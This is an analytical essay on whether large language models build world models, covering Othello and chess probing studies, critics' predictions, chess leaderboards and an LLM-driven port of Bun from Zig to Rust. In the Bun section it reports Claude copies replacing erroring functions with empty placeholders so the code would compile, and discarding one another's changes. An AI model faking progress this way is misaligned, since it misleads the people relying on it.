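*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy in which an eavesdropper on your Othello game keeps calling out legal moves. You then find two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the exact position of the game. You would naturally conclude that the calls depend on the seeds, and you could check by swapping a seed for one of the other sort and listening for a change in the calls.

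Li and colleagues did the equivalent inside the network. If the probe read a white disc on E6, for example, they would adjust the activity in small steps until the probe read a black one, leaving the list of moves unchanged. They repeated the adjustment in later layers, because those layers also draw on earlier activity that still reflects the original board. Editing one layer had some effect, but editing several worked better. In their 2025 paper on defining world models, they compare the activity to scratch paper on which several layers gradually build the board while also using it.

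If the network uses this board, its top-ranked moves should now be those that are legal with a black disc on E6. The researchers took as many of the network's top-ranked moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted as errors both the illegal moves in that set and the legal moves missing from it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Each illegal move displaces a legal one and counts as two errors, so the edited network chose about one illegal move in every 17 positions.

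Some of the edited boards can't occur in a legal game, so the network's training data contained no games that reached them. The network still predicted moves that were legal on those boards. This is the best evidence that it used its internal board to predict moves and didn't just store it.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda and colleagues found why the linear probe had done so badly. The network mainly records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white.

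A linear probe for colour fails here because it can't multiply two variables. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when s × t = +1 and white when s × t = −1, but a linear probe can only compute weighted sums of s and t.

Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and the best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. They could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a single list of numbers to its activations at each layer, without the step-by-step adjustment. Changing the owner of a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

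So the 2022 experiment had produced a false negative. Anyone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network represented the board poorly, when it had a nearly perfect representation in an unexpected form. This makes it hard to show that a network has no world model, because a failed probe may only mean that the researcher looked for the wrong thing.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examines the opposite danger, that a high score may sound more impressive than it is. It compares the probes with a hypothetical board on which discs never change colour. The paper's figures imply that this crude board is right about roughly 80% of squares. The linear probe for black and white did worse, at 74.5%, while the linear probe for mine and yours scored 98.6%, which is 92% of the way from the crude board's score to a perfect one. The claim that the network represents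 the real board therefore survives this test only if the squares are coded as mine and yours.

The championship network looks less impressive by the same comparison. The probe got 9.4% of squares wrong, which is perhaps only halfway from the crude board to a perfect one. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, suggest that a network can have near-perfect board readings while probably memorising patterns in its training games, and they cite Vafa and colleagues' tests of the championship network. But the original readings of that network weren't near-perfect. It would be worth knowing whether a probe for "mine" and "yours" does better, because this is the network that got lost when researchers replaced some of its moves.

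### One board or many local rules

"OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, found a neuron that responds when a move traps a line of discs and then updates the network's representation of the board, according to Cao and colleagues. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who described individual neurons by simple rules and found the neurons for trapping discs mostly in the fifth and sixth layers. Balogh and Jelasity take the 2024 study to show that the network's world model is fragmented. Quanta Magazine makes a similar point by comparing researchers to the blind men in the story of the elephant, who look for an elephant and find bits of snake, tree and rope.

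But a collection of local rules can cover the whole game. A typical rule might be that if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 holds an opponent's disc and C4 one of the player's own, then B4 changes owner. There are 960 such patterns, counting every square where a player can place a disc, every direction and every possible number of trapped discs. A network with a working rule for each would flip discs correctly in any position, including ones nobody has ever reached. Programmers often write Othello software much the same way, checking each direction in turn.

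The more important disagreement is over whether the network uses the board state to choose moves or follows rules that bypass it. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the network's top choices were all legal. If the network computes the board state and then uses it to find legal moves, the full board should be readable at an earlier layer than the legal moves. Early in the game it usually was. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves sometimes appeared at the earlier layer, and this happened more often as the game went on.

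A shortcut may work late in the game because few squares are empty and a growing share of the empty ones are legal moves. But waiting for all 64 squares is a strict test, since the far corner has no bearing on whether A4 is legal. Nanda and colleagues tried less strict versions and got similar results. They also edited the network's internal board in 1,000 late positions and found only 0.112 errors per position, so the network was still using the board there. They suggest it has more than one way of finding legal moves.

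The probe results alone can't show how sophisticated the process is. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh and colleagues read the board from an Othello network with only one layer. In the eight-layer network, Nanda and colleagues' probe already classified 90.9% of squares correctly after the first layer. Much of the board is apparently easy to work out from simple cues, and the remaining layers mostly correct the difficult squares.

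In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision, and found that the models had learned similar features. The 2022 result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network. But these models were trained on the game, so the findings don't show whether a chatbot that has only read about Othello keeps track of a board.

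Cao and colleagues probed the network for the rules as well as the board. Their probes could distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: placing a disc on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and playing out of turn. They also tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples, by measuring how much the network's activity changes from one move to the next. An illegal move scored higher on this measure than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

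They don't claim that the network uses this information. They found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. At that stage, a program that picks moves at random according to the network's probabilities would break the rules about one time in 14, while a program that always takes the top move would almost never do so. A critic and a defender could therefore report very different failure rates for the same network by picking moves differently.

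### The board at the moment of an illegal chess move

Before the Othello work, Toshniwal and colleagues tested chess networks in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), using a notation that gives the square a piece leaves followed by the square it moves to. They gave a network the opening moves of a game and the first half of the next move, such as "f1", and looked at how it completed the move. In their example, White's bishop on f1 can reach e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A network that names one of these squares seems to be keeping track of where the bishop is and whether its path is clear. This test is more informative than asking for any legal move, because the network can't answer by moving a different piece, but it still measures only behaviour.

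In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen trained linear probes on the internal activations of a network trained on chess games. Each probe classified one square as empty or as holding one of the six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possibilities. The board isn't a linear function of the list of moves, so if a linear probe can read it from the activations, the network must have done most of the computation needed to get from the moves to the board.

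Balogh and Jelasity built similar probes for their chess networks and report that the probes were about as accurate as Karvonen's, and sometimes more accurate. They also came close to directly testing Kreinin and Marcus's explanation for illegal moves. One of their adversaries chose legal moves that made the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. Whenever the network responded with an illegal move, the researchers checked whether it would have been legal on the probe's board.

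If a wrong board caused the mistake, the answer should usually be yes. In the networks trained on only 500,000 games, 26% to 58% of the illegal moves were legal on the probe's board. In the networks trained on the three largest collections, the figure was only 2% to 19%. (One sentence in the paper describes the percentages the other way round, but its conclusion makes sense only on this reading.)

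In the better-trained networks, most illegal moves were illegal even on the board that a probe could read from the network. We'd expect this if the network represented the board but didn't use that representation properly. The adversary was also trying to corrupt the representation, which should have made errors in it more common than usual.

There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

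- Some of the numbers are small. The network trained on 16 million human games to predict the next token gave way to this adversary in only about 60 of 1,000 games, so its 19% amounts to roughly a dozen moves.
- Not every failure was an ordinary illegal move. For one network trained on 10 million random games, about three-quarters of this adversary's successes came when the network wrongly declared the game over. If the comparison included those, it would understate how often a wrong board was to blame.
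- The probe read the last layer, where the network has nearly finished choosing its move. The network may have used a different and less accurate board in an earlier layer.

The last objection also applies to another of Balogh and Jelasity's findings. They calculated which changes to the last layer would most affect the probe's board and which would most affect the predicted move, and found that the two sets of changes were almost unrelated. They conclude that the board has little causal role in most of the networks. But a network that had used the board to choose its move might no longer need it by the last layer. The Othello researchers edited several layers for this reason.

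Balogh and Jelasity also trained some networks to report the board as well as predict moves. When they trained on 16 million human games, the probe read essentially every square correctly in ordinary games, but learning to report the board hardly helped the network play legally. Their strongest adversary still forced an illegal reply in about 35% of games after familiar openings and 80% after each side had made 30 random moves. The network's representation of the board may have been less accurate in those strange positions, but teaching a network to represent the board doesn't guarantee that it will use that representation.

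These results fit Kreinin's explanation better than one might expect. Kreinin wrote that LLMs haven't learned that "to make legal moves, you need to know where the pieces are". A network that represents the pieces but moves without regard to them would match that description quite well. The results fit less well with his view that tracking the pieces would hardly help with prediction, because networks trained only to predict the next move represented most of the pieces anyway. In the network trained on human games, the probe was correct on 92% of the squares that contained a piece or that it classified as occupied.

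Marcus blamed illegal moves on the lack of a proper model "of the board and the rules". If a move is illegal on the board the network represents internally, he can say the network lacks the rules. But then any illegal move confirms his explanation, whatever a probe finds, unless he says how to recognize a network that has the rules but applies them incorrectly.

Balogh and Jelasity's networks had seen only chess, and had 86 million weights. The systems that Kreinin and Marcus discussed were general LLMs, which are far larger and saw chess as a tiny part of their training. To test the explanation on a general LLM, researchers could proceed as follows:

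1. Choose an LLM with public weights and have it play several thousand games from the list of moves alone, against an opponent that plays weak or random legal moves.
2. Train probes on every layer to read the board, and compare them with a crude board on which, say, pieces never disappear when captured.
3. At each illegal move, compare the probe's board with the real one, especially on the squares that make the move illegal. Do the same at legal moves in equally unusual positions.
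4. Correct the mistaken squares in the network's activity and see whether the illegal moves disappear.

Marcus's explanation predicts that by the middle of the game the probes would do little better than the crude board. If they instead recovered the board accurately, and most of the illegal moves were also illegal on the recovered board, he would be wrong about what's missing. If the LLM tried to move a knight that was no longer there, the probes showed a knight on that square, and removing it from the LLM's internal representation changed the move, then the LLM was using an outdated model of the board.

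### Space and simple facts in general language models

Researchers have found some structured representations in general-purpose LLMs as well as in models trained on a single game. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly.

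This is weaker evidence than the Othello result because the sentence contained the answer. A probe that detects the word "above" would do just as well as one that detects where the cup is. In Othello, no word in the list of moves indicates who owns a square.

Tehenan and colleagues also tested whether the relations were arranged like directions in space. If they were, "above" and "below" should point in opposite directions, and "above and right" should be close to the sum of "above" and "right". After the researchers reduced the activity to the few dimensions that best captured the differences between relations, both predictions nearly held, and the sum was on average about 6° from the combined relation. In the full activity, the average angle was 67°, and "in front" and "behind" were barely opposite. The arrangement therefore exists only in a small part of the network's activity. It could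 also reflect the words, since a sentence containing both "above" and "right" might well produce something like the sum of their separate effects.

They then added these directions to the network's activity and report evidence that the model uses them. They counted an attempt as successful if the output contained the intended word, so an edit that only made the word "below" more likely would count. A harder test would be to tell the model that the cup is above the table and the lamp is above the cup, edit the activity to move the cup below the table, and ask about the lamp. If the network has a model of the scene, its answer about the lamp should change, even though the edit didn't directly concern the lamp.

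Marcus himself mentions a study in which Feng, Russell and Steinhardt argue that LLMs can encode simple facts faithfully without decoding them faithfully, so their answers don't reliably reflect the information they encode. He suspects that encoding will also fail once the facts become more numerous and complicated. He may be right, but for the simple facts in the study, a wrong answer would be poor evidence that the LLM had no representation of them.

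*Arithmetic in the Wild* and Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment on Gemma, both from 2026, show that such representations can affect the output of general LLMs. Neither shows an LLM tracking a detailed scene through dozens of changes the way the Othello network tracks its board.

Outsiders can't use probes on a commercial LLM whose weights are secret, but they can check whether its mistakes are consistent. If the LLM relies on one mistaken model, it should make the same mistake however someone asks. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o's mistakes were consistent across different wordings and languages, but its answers often conflicted when substantially different prompts depended on the same information. This is evidence against a single model behind all the answers, though GPT-4o may have had one and failed to use it for some kinds of question.

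### Marcus's one exception

In June 2025, Marcus wrote that Othello was the only case in which he had seen solid evidence of a system that "reliably maintains and uses a full model of even modest complexity". As far as he knew, nobody had derived a world model from a network in any other domain, including more complicated games.

Karvonen had already published his chess probes in March 2024. Marcus's statement was therefore out of date when he made it if deriving a world model means reading a board from a network's activity, but it was better supported if it means showing that the network reliably maintains and uses the board. Balogh and Jelasity could read the board from their chess networks, but that representation seemed to have little influence on many of the moves. Tehenan and colleagues studied fixed scenes described in a sentence or two, which don't test whether a model can track changes.

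The evidence about Othello has become stronger since 2022. Nanda and colleagues found a simpler encoding of the board and confirmed that editing it changes the network's moves. The 2026 comparison with a crude board ruled out the most obvious way a probe might overstate what the network represents. Marcus's caution in calling this an "alleged" world model is now hard to justify for the network trained on random games. That network has some kind of world model, unless a world model must be explicit in Marcus's sense.

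That doesn't show that ChatGPT had a model of the board when it moved its queen over a knight. OpenAI could run the experiment on its own models because it has their weights, but critics and defenders outside the company can only run it on models whose weights are public.

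## Whether today's failures show a permanent limit

If OpenAI looked inside ChatGPT and found no representation of a chessboard, we would know that one network lacks a world model of chess. The claim that no language model will ever have one also covers networks that nobody has trained yet, which no experiment on ChatGPT can test.

To show that today's failures reflect a permanent limit, a critic has to identify a cause that future models will share. If a model fails because it is small, or because it saw few unusual games in training, its successor may succeed. The cause has to be common to all language models, such as their architecture or the way developers train them, and it has to prevent them from developing the ability, not just make that less likely.

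### A straight line and a parabola

Kreinin explains in a footnote that when he says LLMs will "never" do certain things, he means it in the sense that y = ax + b will never represent a parabola. We can prove the claim about lines without drawing any. At x = 0, 1 and 2, a straight line has the heights b, a + b and 2a + b, so the middle height is always halfway between the other two. The parabola y = x² has the heights 0, 1 and 4, and 1 isn't halfway between 0 and 4, so no choice of a and b can make the line match the parabola.

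A similar proof about LLMs would have to cover every possible setting of their weights. No such proof could show that they can't track a board, because the Othello network, a transformer trained only to predict the next token, tracks its board. The proven limits on networks that have to answer immediately don't help Kreinin much either, because a model can often write out its steps.

So Kreinin's reason has to come from training. But even if predicting text doesn't compel a model to learn about the world, that supports only his weak claim, that nobody can count on a model doing so by accident. It doesn't show that this won't happen next year, or that developers can't find out what makes it more likely. Nothing compels animals to evolve eyes, yet eyes have evolved many times because they're useful. His predictions about what LLMs will "never" do depend on training preventing them from forming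 a world model, and he doesn't argue for that.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) make a more careful case in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*. They accept that LLMs represent some facts about objects and space, but point out that no training objective forces these representations to be consistent or to update correctly. They add that many states of the world can produce the same text, so more text may not be enough for a model to work out which state is being described. For example, "She put the cup down" could describe events in many different rooms. This is a serious problem for learning about rooms, but it can't explain a missing knight, because a full list of chess moves determines the position exactly.

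Alaswad and colleagues also invented a game, FLUX, and described its rules in ordinary English. Agents trained on a simulator of the game won about 79% of the time, while LLMs given only the text won 11%. The trained agents had both an explicit record of the game's state and a lot of practice, so the experiment can't show which of the two led to their higher win rate. It does suggest that LLMs in 2026 could still play a simple new game badly.

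The argument about objectives also applies to systems that don't learn from text. Training a system to predict video doesn't guarantee that it will learn physics, and the network that predicted planetary orbits didn't find Newton's law even though it learned from positions rather than sentences. If the lack of a guarantee showed a permanent limit, most of the systems that critics hope will replace LLMs would have that limit too.

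Kreinin's comparison also raises the problem of what counts as a line. Ten short straight lines, joined end to end between x = 0 and x = 1, follow the parabola to within 0.0025. Someone who had said that a line could never follow the parabola could fairly reply that ten lines aren't one line. Kreinin expected the same dispute about LLMs, and worried that if a system clearly modeled the world, a critic might say it wasn't a true LLM. He trusted people arguing in good faith to settle the matter, since "LLM" has a fairly technical meaning that includes transformers, tokens and next-token prediction.

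By that standard, a program that passes its chess positions to a chess engine doesn't count as a success for LLMs. Reinforcement learning is harder to exclude, because developers had already used it on the models that gave Kreinin his bad answers in 2025. He counted those answers against LLMs, so he can't exclude a later model just because its developers used more reinforcement learning.

### A bet about image generators

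In 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bet $100 against almost the same inference. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 kept mixing up the details of his requests. A reader called Vitor thought that such mistakes were fundamental and came from the lack of an internal world model. Alexander thought that bigger models would stop making them.

They agreed on five prompts, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. A model would produce ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, at least one of the ten was right in every detail for three of the five prompts. He claimed victory within months, based on pictures from a Google model, but withdrew the claim after readers disputed whether the pictures met the terms. In 2025 GPT-4o's image generator met the terms, and Vitor conceded.

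Marcus and other critics replied that a system can get a few prompts right and still have the underlying fault, because it can learn more combinations of objects without grasping how the parts of a scene relate. They may be right, but Vitor had inferred the fault from the mistakes, so once the mistakes stopped, the critics needed other evidence for it. They can look for new mistakes, though if those also disappear with the next model, treating mistakes as permanent limits starts to look like a bad way to forecast.

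The bet is weaker support for Alexander's view that size was enough. DALL-E 2 produced a picture by gradually removing noise, whereas GPT-4o's generator predicts a picture piece by piece, much as an LLM predicts text. The failure might therefore have been permanent for DALL-E 2's design, though not for image generators in general. We also can't infer from one bet how often such failures go away, especially since people remember the predictions of failure that turned out wrong and rarely write posts about what a model still can't do.

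### Kreinin's predictions

Kreinin admitted when he made his predictions that they might later make him look stupid. Fourteen months is a short time to judge them, and most have no deadline.

| Prediction of August 2025 | Record to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A breakthrough will give machines a general ability to model new worlds | Investors have funded several attempts; no clear success yet |
| Another will let machines learn from far less data (he called this a guess) | Open |
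| LLMs by themselves won't lead to general machine intelligence | Open, and people disagree about what would count |
| LLMs will never deal with large code bases "autonomously" | In trouble, depending on what "autonomously" means |
| LLMs will never reliably know what they don't know, or stop making things up | Still standing |
| LLMs will always teach standard material well yet fail basic new questions on the same subject | Still standing, with fewer easy examples |

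Kreinin's prediction about LLMs making things up can't be proved wrong unless he names an error rate. After a good deal of pressure to agree, Claude Sonnet 5 said it had made two citation errors in the July 2026 argument that led to jonathan's chess post: it gave a wrong identifier for one paper and cited another that didn't match its claim. A few errors like these show that LLMs aren't perfectly reliable, but no person is either.

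The last prediction has a similar problem, because critics can always look for a more unusual question. The results on FLUX fit the prediction, and so does GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to keep a grid up to date through 64 simple changes. But "basic" has to mean basic for people. If critics need ever harder questions to find a failure, evidence against the prediction is building, even though no single answer refutes it.

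### How well LLMs play chess now

Kreinin predicted that LLMs wouldn't be able to manage a large program because they hadn't learned to track the pieces in chess, even after reading everything written about the game.

Published results on current models seem to contradict each other. The summary that jonathan published rates Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on ChessBench, at 1149, about the level of a novice or casual player. It also reports that even the best model loses up to 8.5% of its games through illegal moves. Another public leaderboard has LLMs play chess programs with known ratings on the chess site Lichess. It rates the same model at 2178, the level of a strong club player, and reports that 99.7% of its moves were legal at the first attempt.

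The two sources' figures on legal moves are more consistent than they seem. A player whose moves are legal 99.7% of the time has about an 8.6% chance of making at least one illegal move in 30 (1 − 0.997³⁰ ≈ 0.086). If ChessBench ends a game at the first illegal move, both figures may reflect similar behaviour. Three illegal moves in a thousand is also close to the two in a thousand that the former school player on Hacker News guessed as his own rate.

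The two ratings of strength do conflict. Ratings from different sites aren't interchangeable, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about a thousand points. The higher rating is based on only 18 games, in which the model used a high reasoning setting and got a second try after an illegal move. Still, the leaderboard's 95% confidence interval runs from 1973 to 2384, so luck alone wouldn't explain the gap from the lower rating of 1149. The lower rating in jonathan's post comes from an LLM's summary, which doesn't give the settings. The higher rating is better documented and deserves more weight, at least for games against programs. According to the leaderboard's notes, LLMs are expected to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a weakness.

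The best models are also far ahead of the rest. Kolasani and colleagues tested more than 50 models in 2025 and found that only the most powerful reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. They rated o3, at its low reasoning setting, at 758. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, from the same project, describes the more capable reasoning models of 2025 as having "nailed both instruction following and chess skill". That overstates o3's ability, and stronger models still made mistakes. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 forfeited a game to GPT-5.1 by making a second illegal move.

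Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 improved significantly on Gemini 2.5 in a competition the company set up with Kaggle, a platform for AI contests. The models play each other, so the ranking doesn't measure how well they would play against a person. Kelly also takes the models' written reasoning as a sign of real chess strategy. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is a good reason to be wary of that inference.

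These results refute the claim that LLMs can't play mostly legal chess. They don't show whether current models can track the pieces in a game like Kreinin's, because the leaderboard with the 99.7% figure gives the model the full board position before every move. They also can't show what models learn about chess without being deliberately trained on it. Kreinin was probably close to right when he wrote that nobody bothers to improve LLMs at chess, but a company that advertises its chess ranking has a reason to train for it.

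### Half a million lines of code

Kreinin had little luck with AI programming tools in 2025. When he asked one of them, Cursor, to replace f(obj) and g(obj) with obj.f() and obj.g() throughout some code, it occasionally mixed up f and g. He was puzzled that other people reported great results. He thought LLMs would never handle a large code base autonomously, because they would need a model of the program to do so.

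One commenter on the essay praised him for making a claim that could turn out false, and gave 80% odds that LLMs would do it within two years, by August 2027, without fundamental changes to their architecture. Another commenter warned that a lot depends on what "deal with" and "autonomously" mean.

In May 2026 a team of LLMs rewrote Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner supervised the work. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Many of its crashes came from using memory after the program had released it, or from releasing it twice. Rust catches many such mistakes before a program runs.

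Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other copies of Claude worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data, and saved the results in a file for later copies to read. After a trial on three files, Sumner had the copies translate all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two more looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. Up to 64 copies worked at once.

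At first none of the code worked, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Copies of Claude fixed those and then started on the failures in Bun's tests. Eleven days after the project began, the new version passed the whole test suite on all six types of system Bun supports. The suite makes over a million checks on some of them, and Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

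Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. He also used a Claude model that the company hadn't yet released. But outsiders can check part of his account. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that didn't yet have a full public release. This supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already distributing the Rust version to its users.

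Whether the Bun port refutes Kreinin's prediction depends on what "autonomously" means. Copies of Claude wrote and reviewed the code, and when something went wrong Sumner tried to change their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. If "autonomously" only means that nobody writes the code by hand, the prediction has already failed. But Sumner chose the project and the overall method, and he spent most of the 11 days reading the output and looking for problems. Early on, several copies disrupted one another's work with commands that set aside or discarded recent changes. Later, when he wanted all the parts to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He noticed both problems and rewrote the instructions. Without him the project might well have failed, so the port doesn't refute the prediction if "autonomously" means without supervision.

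The evidence has weakened his reason for the prediction more than the prediction itself. A line-by-line port is a favourable test for an LLM, because the old program specifies what every part of the new one should do, and the tests reveal many of the mistakes. Much of the work needs only a local understanding of the code, but some of it needed more. In one case, a reviewing copy of Claude noticed that the new code would release a piece of memory while another part of the program was still waiting to use it, and that the other part would then release it again. The code looked plausible and compiled. To find the mistake, the reviewer had to work out what would happen when the program ran, which is similar to keeping track of a chess piece. Sumner picked this example from many, so it shows that the model can find such a mistake but doesn't show how often it does.

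Sumner lists 19 known mistakes that got through and broke something that used to work, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means something different. For example, Bun's Zig code put an important step inside a check that runs in every version of the program. The translation put it inside a similar-looking Rust check, which the compiler leaves out of the finished version. The step was left out too, so reloading a web page after an edit failed in certain cases.

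Kreinin could use this mistake as an excellent example of copying the form and missing the meaning. But a tired human translator could easily make it too, and 19 known cases in a program of this size don't suggest a general inability to tell form from meaning.

Libraryofbabel also doubted that LLMs could ever build a good model of an unfamiliar code base, because they can't change their weights while they work. Models at the time did have this limitation. In the Bun port, though, every later copy could read the guide and the file about memory, which did some of what new weights would have done, so the system as a whole was not limited in the same way as the network.

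### What LeCun and Marcus propose instead

In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported, Yann LeCun described the industry's expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". He thinks that a machine needs to predict what will happen after it acts, so that it can compare possible actions and plan. He said that this will require learning from images, video, sound and scientific measurements as well as text. His case against LLMs doesn't depend on their failing at chess or programming.

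LeCun grants that LLMs are useful. He accepts that they are getting very good at writing code, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, so the Bun port doesn't contradict his view. His criticism is about how they deal with physical reality. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at a conference in July 2026 he called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as industrial sensor data, and linked this to the absence of household robots and fully self-driving cars. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he argued at the same event that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

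That is a better reason than Kreinin's to expect a lasting limit, since it identifies something that text leaves out, but it supports a narrower limit. Written moves fully specify a chess position, and source code contains most of the information about a program, so LeCun's argument gives no reason to expect failure at either. The missing robots are also weak evidence, because engineers had failed to build them for decades before LLMs existed. And if developers train LLMs on video and sensor data as well, the argument about text no longer applies to the resulting systems, whatever they are called.

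LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and started AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build world models. Others are making similar moves. Louis Castricato left his doctoral studies at Brown after more than seven years of research on LLMs, then founded Overworld. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2026), that the fundamental research was basically over. Kreinin predicted a breakthrough in world models, and this money makes one more likely, but it isn't evidence that one has happened. Investors have put far more into LLMs, and LeCun doesn't think that makes those investors right. The News International noted that he gave no definite date for AMI's first world model.

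Marcus wishes LeCun well but expects him to fail. He wants to combine neural networks with the hand-written rules and symbols of older AI to get the explicit knowledge he thinks is necessary. One of his reasons for doubting LeCun is that a fairly large team at Meta spent several years on LeCun's approach and produced little. Like the argument against LLMs, this infers future failure from past failure, so it needs a reason to expect the failures to continue. Marcus's reason is that opaque networks don't support reliable reasoning, but the evidence for this is mostly the failures themselves.

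The Bun port still gives Marcus some support. The project relied on a compiler, which is a large set of explicit rules, to find thousands of errors. Marcus could reasonably say that the neural network succeeded because the project combined it with the kind of system he recommends. Defenders of LLMs could reply that an ordinary LLM and existing programming tools were enough in this case, and that nobody had to rebuild the network around explicit knowledge.

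### What would count against each side

One clear success could refute any of Kreinin's predictions about what LLMs will "never" do. For code, someone could give an LLM system an unfamiliar program of half a million lines and three months of real user requests to handle without supervision. Experienced engineers would judge the results without knowing who had done the work. If the system did as well as a competent team on several programs, Kreinin would be wrong even on a strict reading of "autonomously". For chess, an LLM with no chess engine and only the list of moves to work from would have to make illegal moves no more often than humans do, over several hundred games against deliberately weak play.

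Defenders who expect these failures to disappear should also say when. The commenter's 80% forecast will look poor if no test like the first has succeeded by August 2027. A longer test could use a new game each year, with rules as simple as those of FLUX, so that developers couldn't train on it beforehand. Suppose several generations of much better-trained LLMs kept losing track of such games, while a different kind of system learned them from the same written rules with no more practice. Defenders would then have to seriously consider that the design of LLMs limits them. If the LLMs' errors kept falling, there would be fewer failures for a permanent limit to explain.

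LeCun's position would weaken if a robot controlled by an LLM trained mainly on text learned ordinary housework in homes it had never seen. It would also weaken, though more slowly, if AMI's world models still planned no better than LLMs after years of ample money and data. An opaque network that kept an accurate record of a long, unfamiliar situation without outside tools would be evidence against Marcus's position. A hybrid system that removed errors that LLMs of similar cost kept making would support his view better than another list of LLM mistakes.
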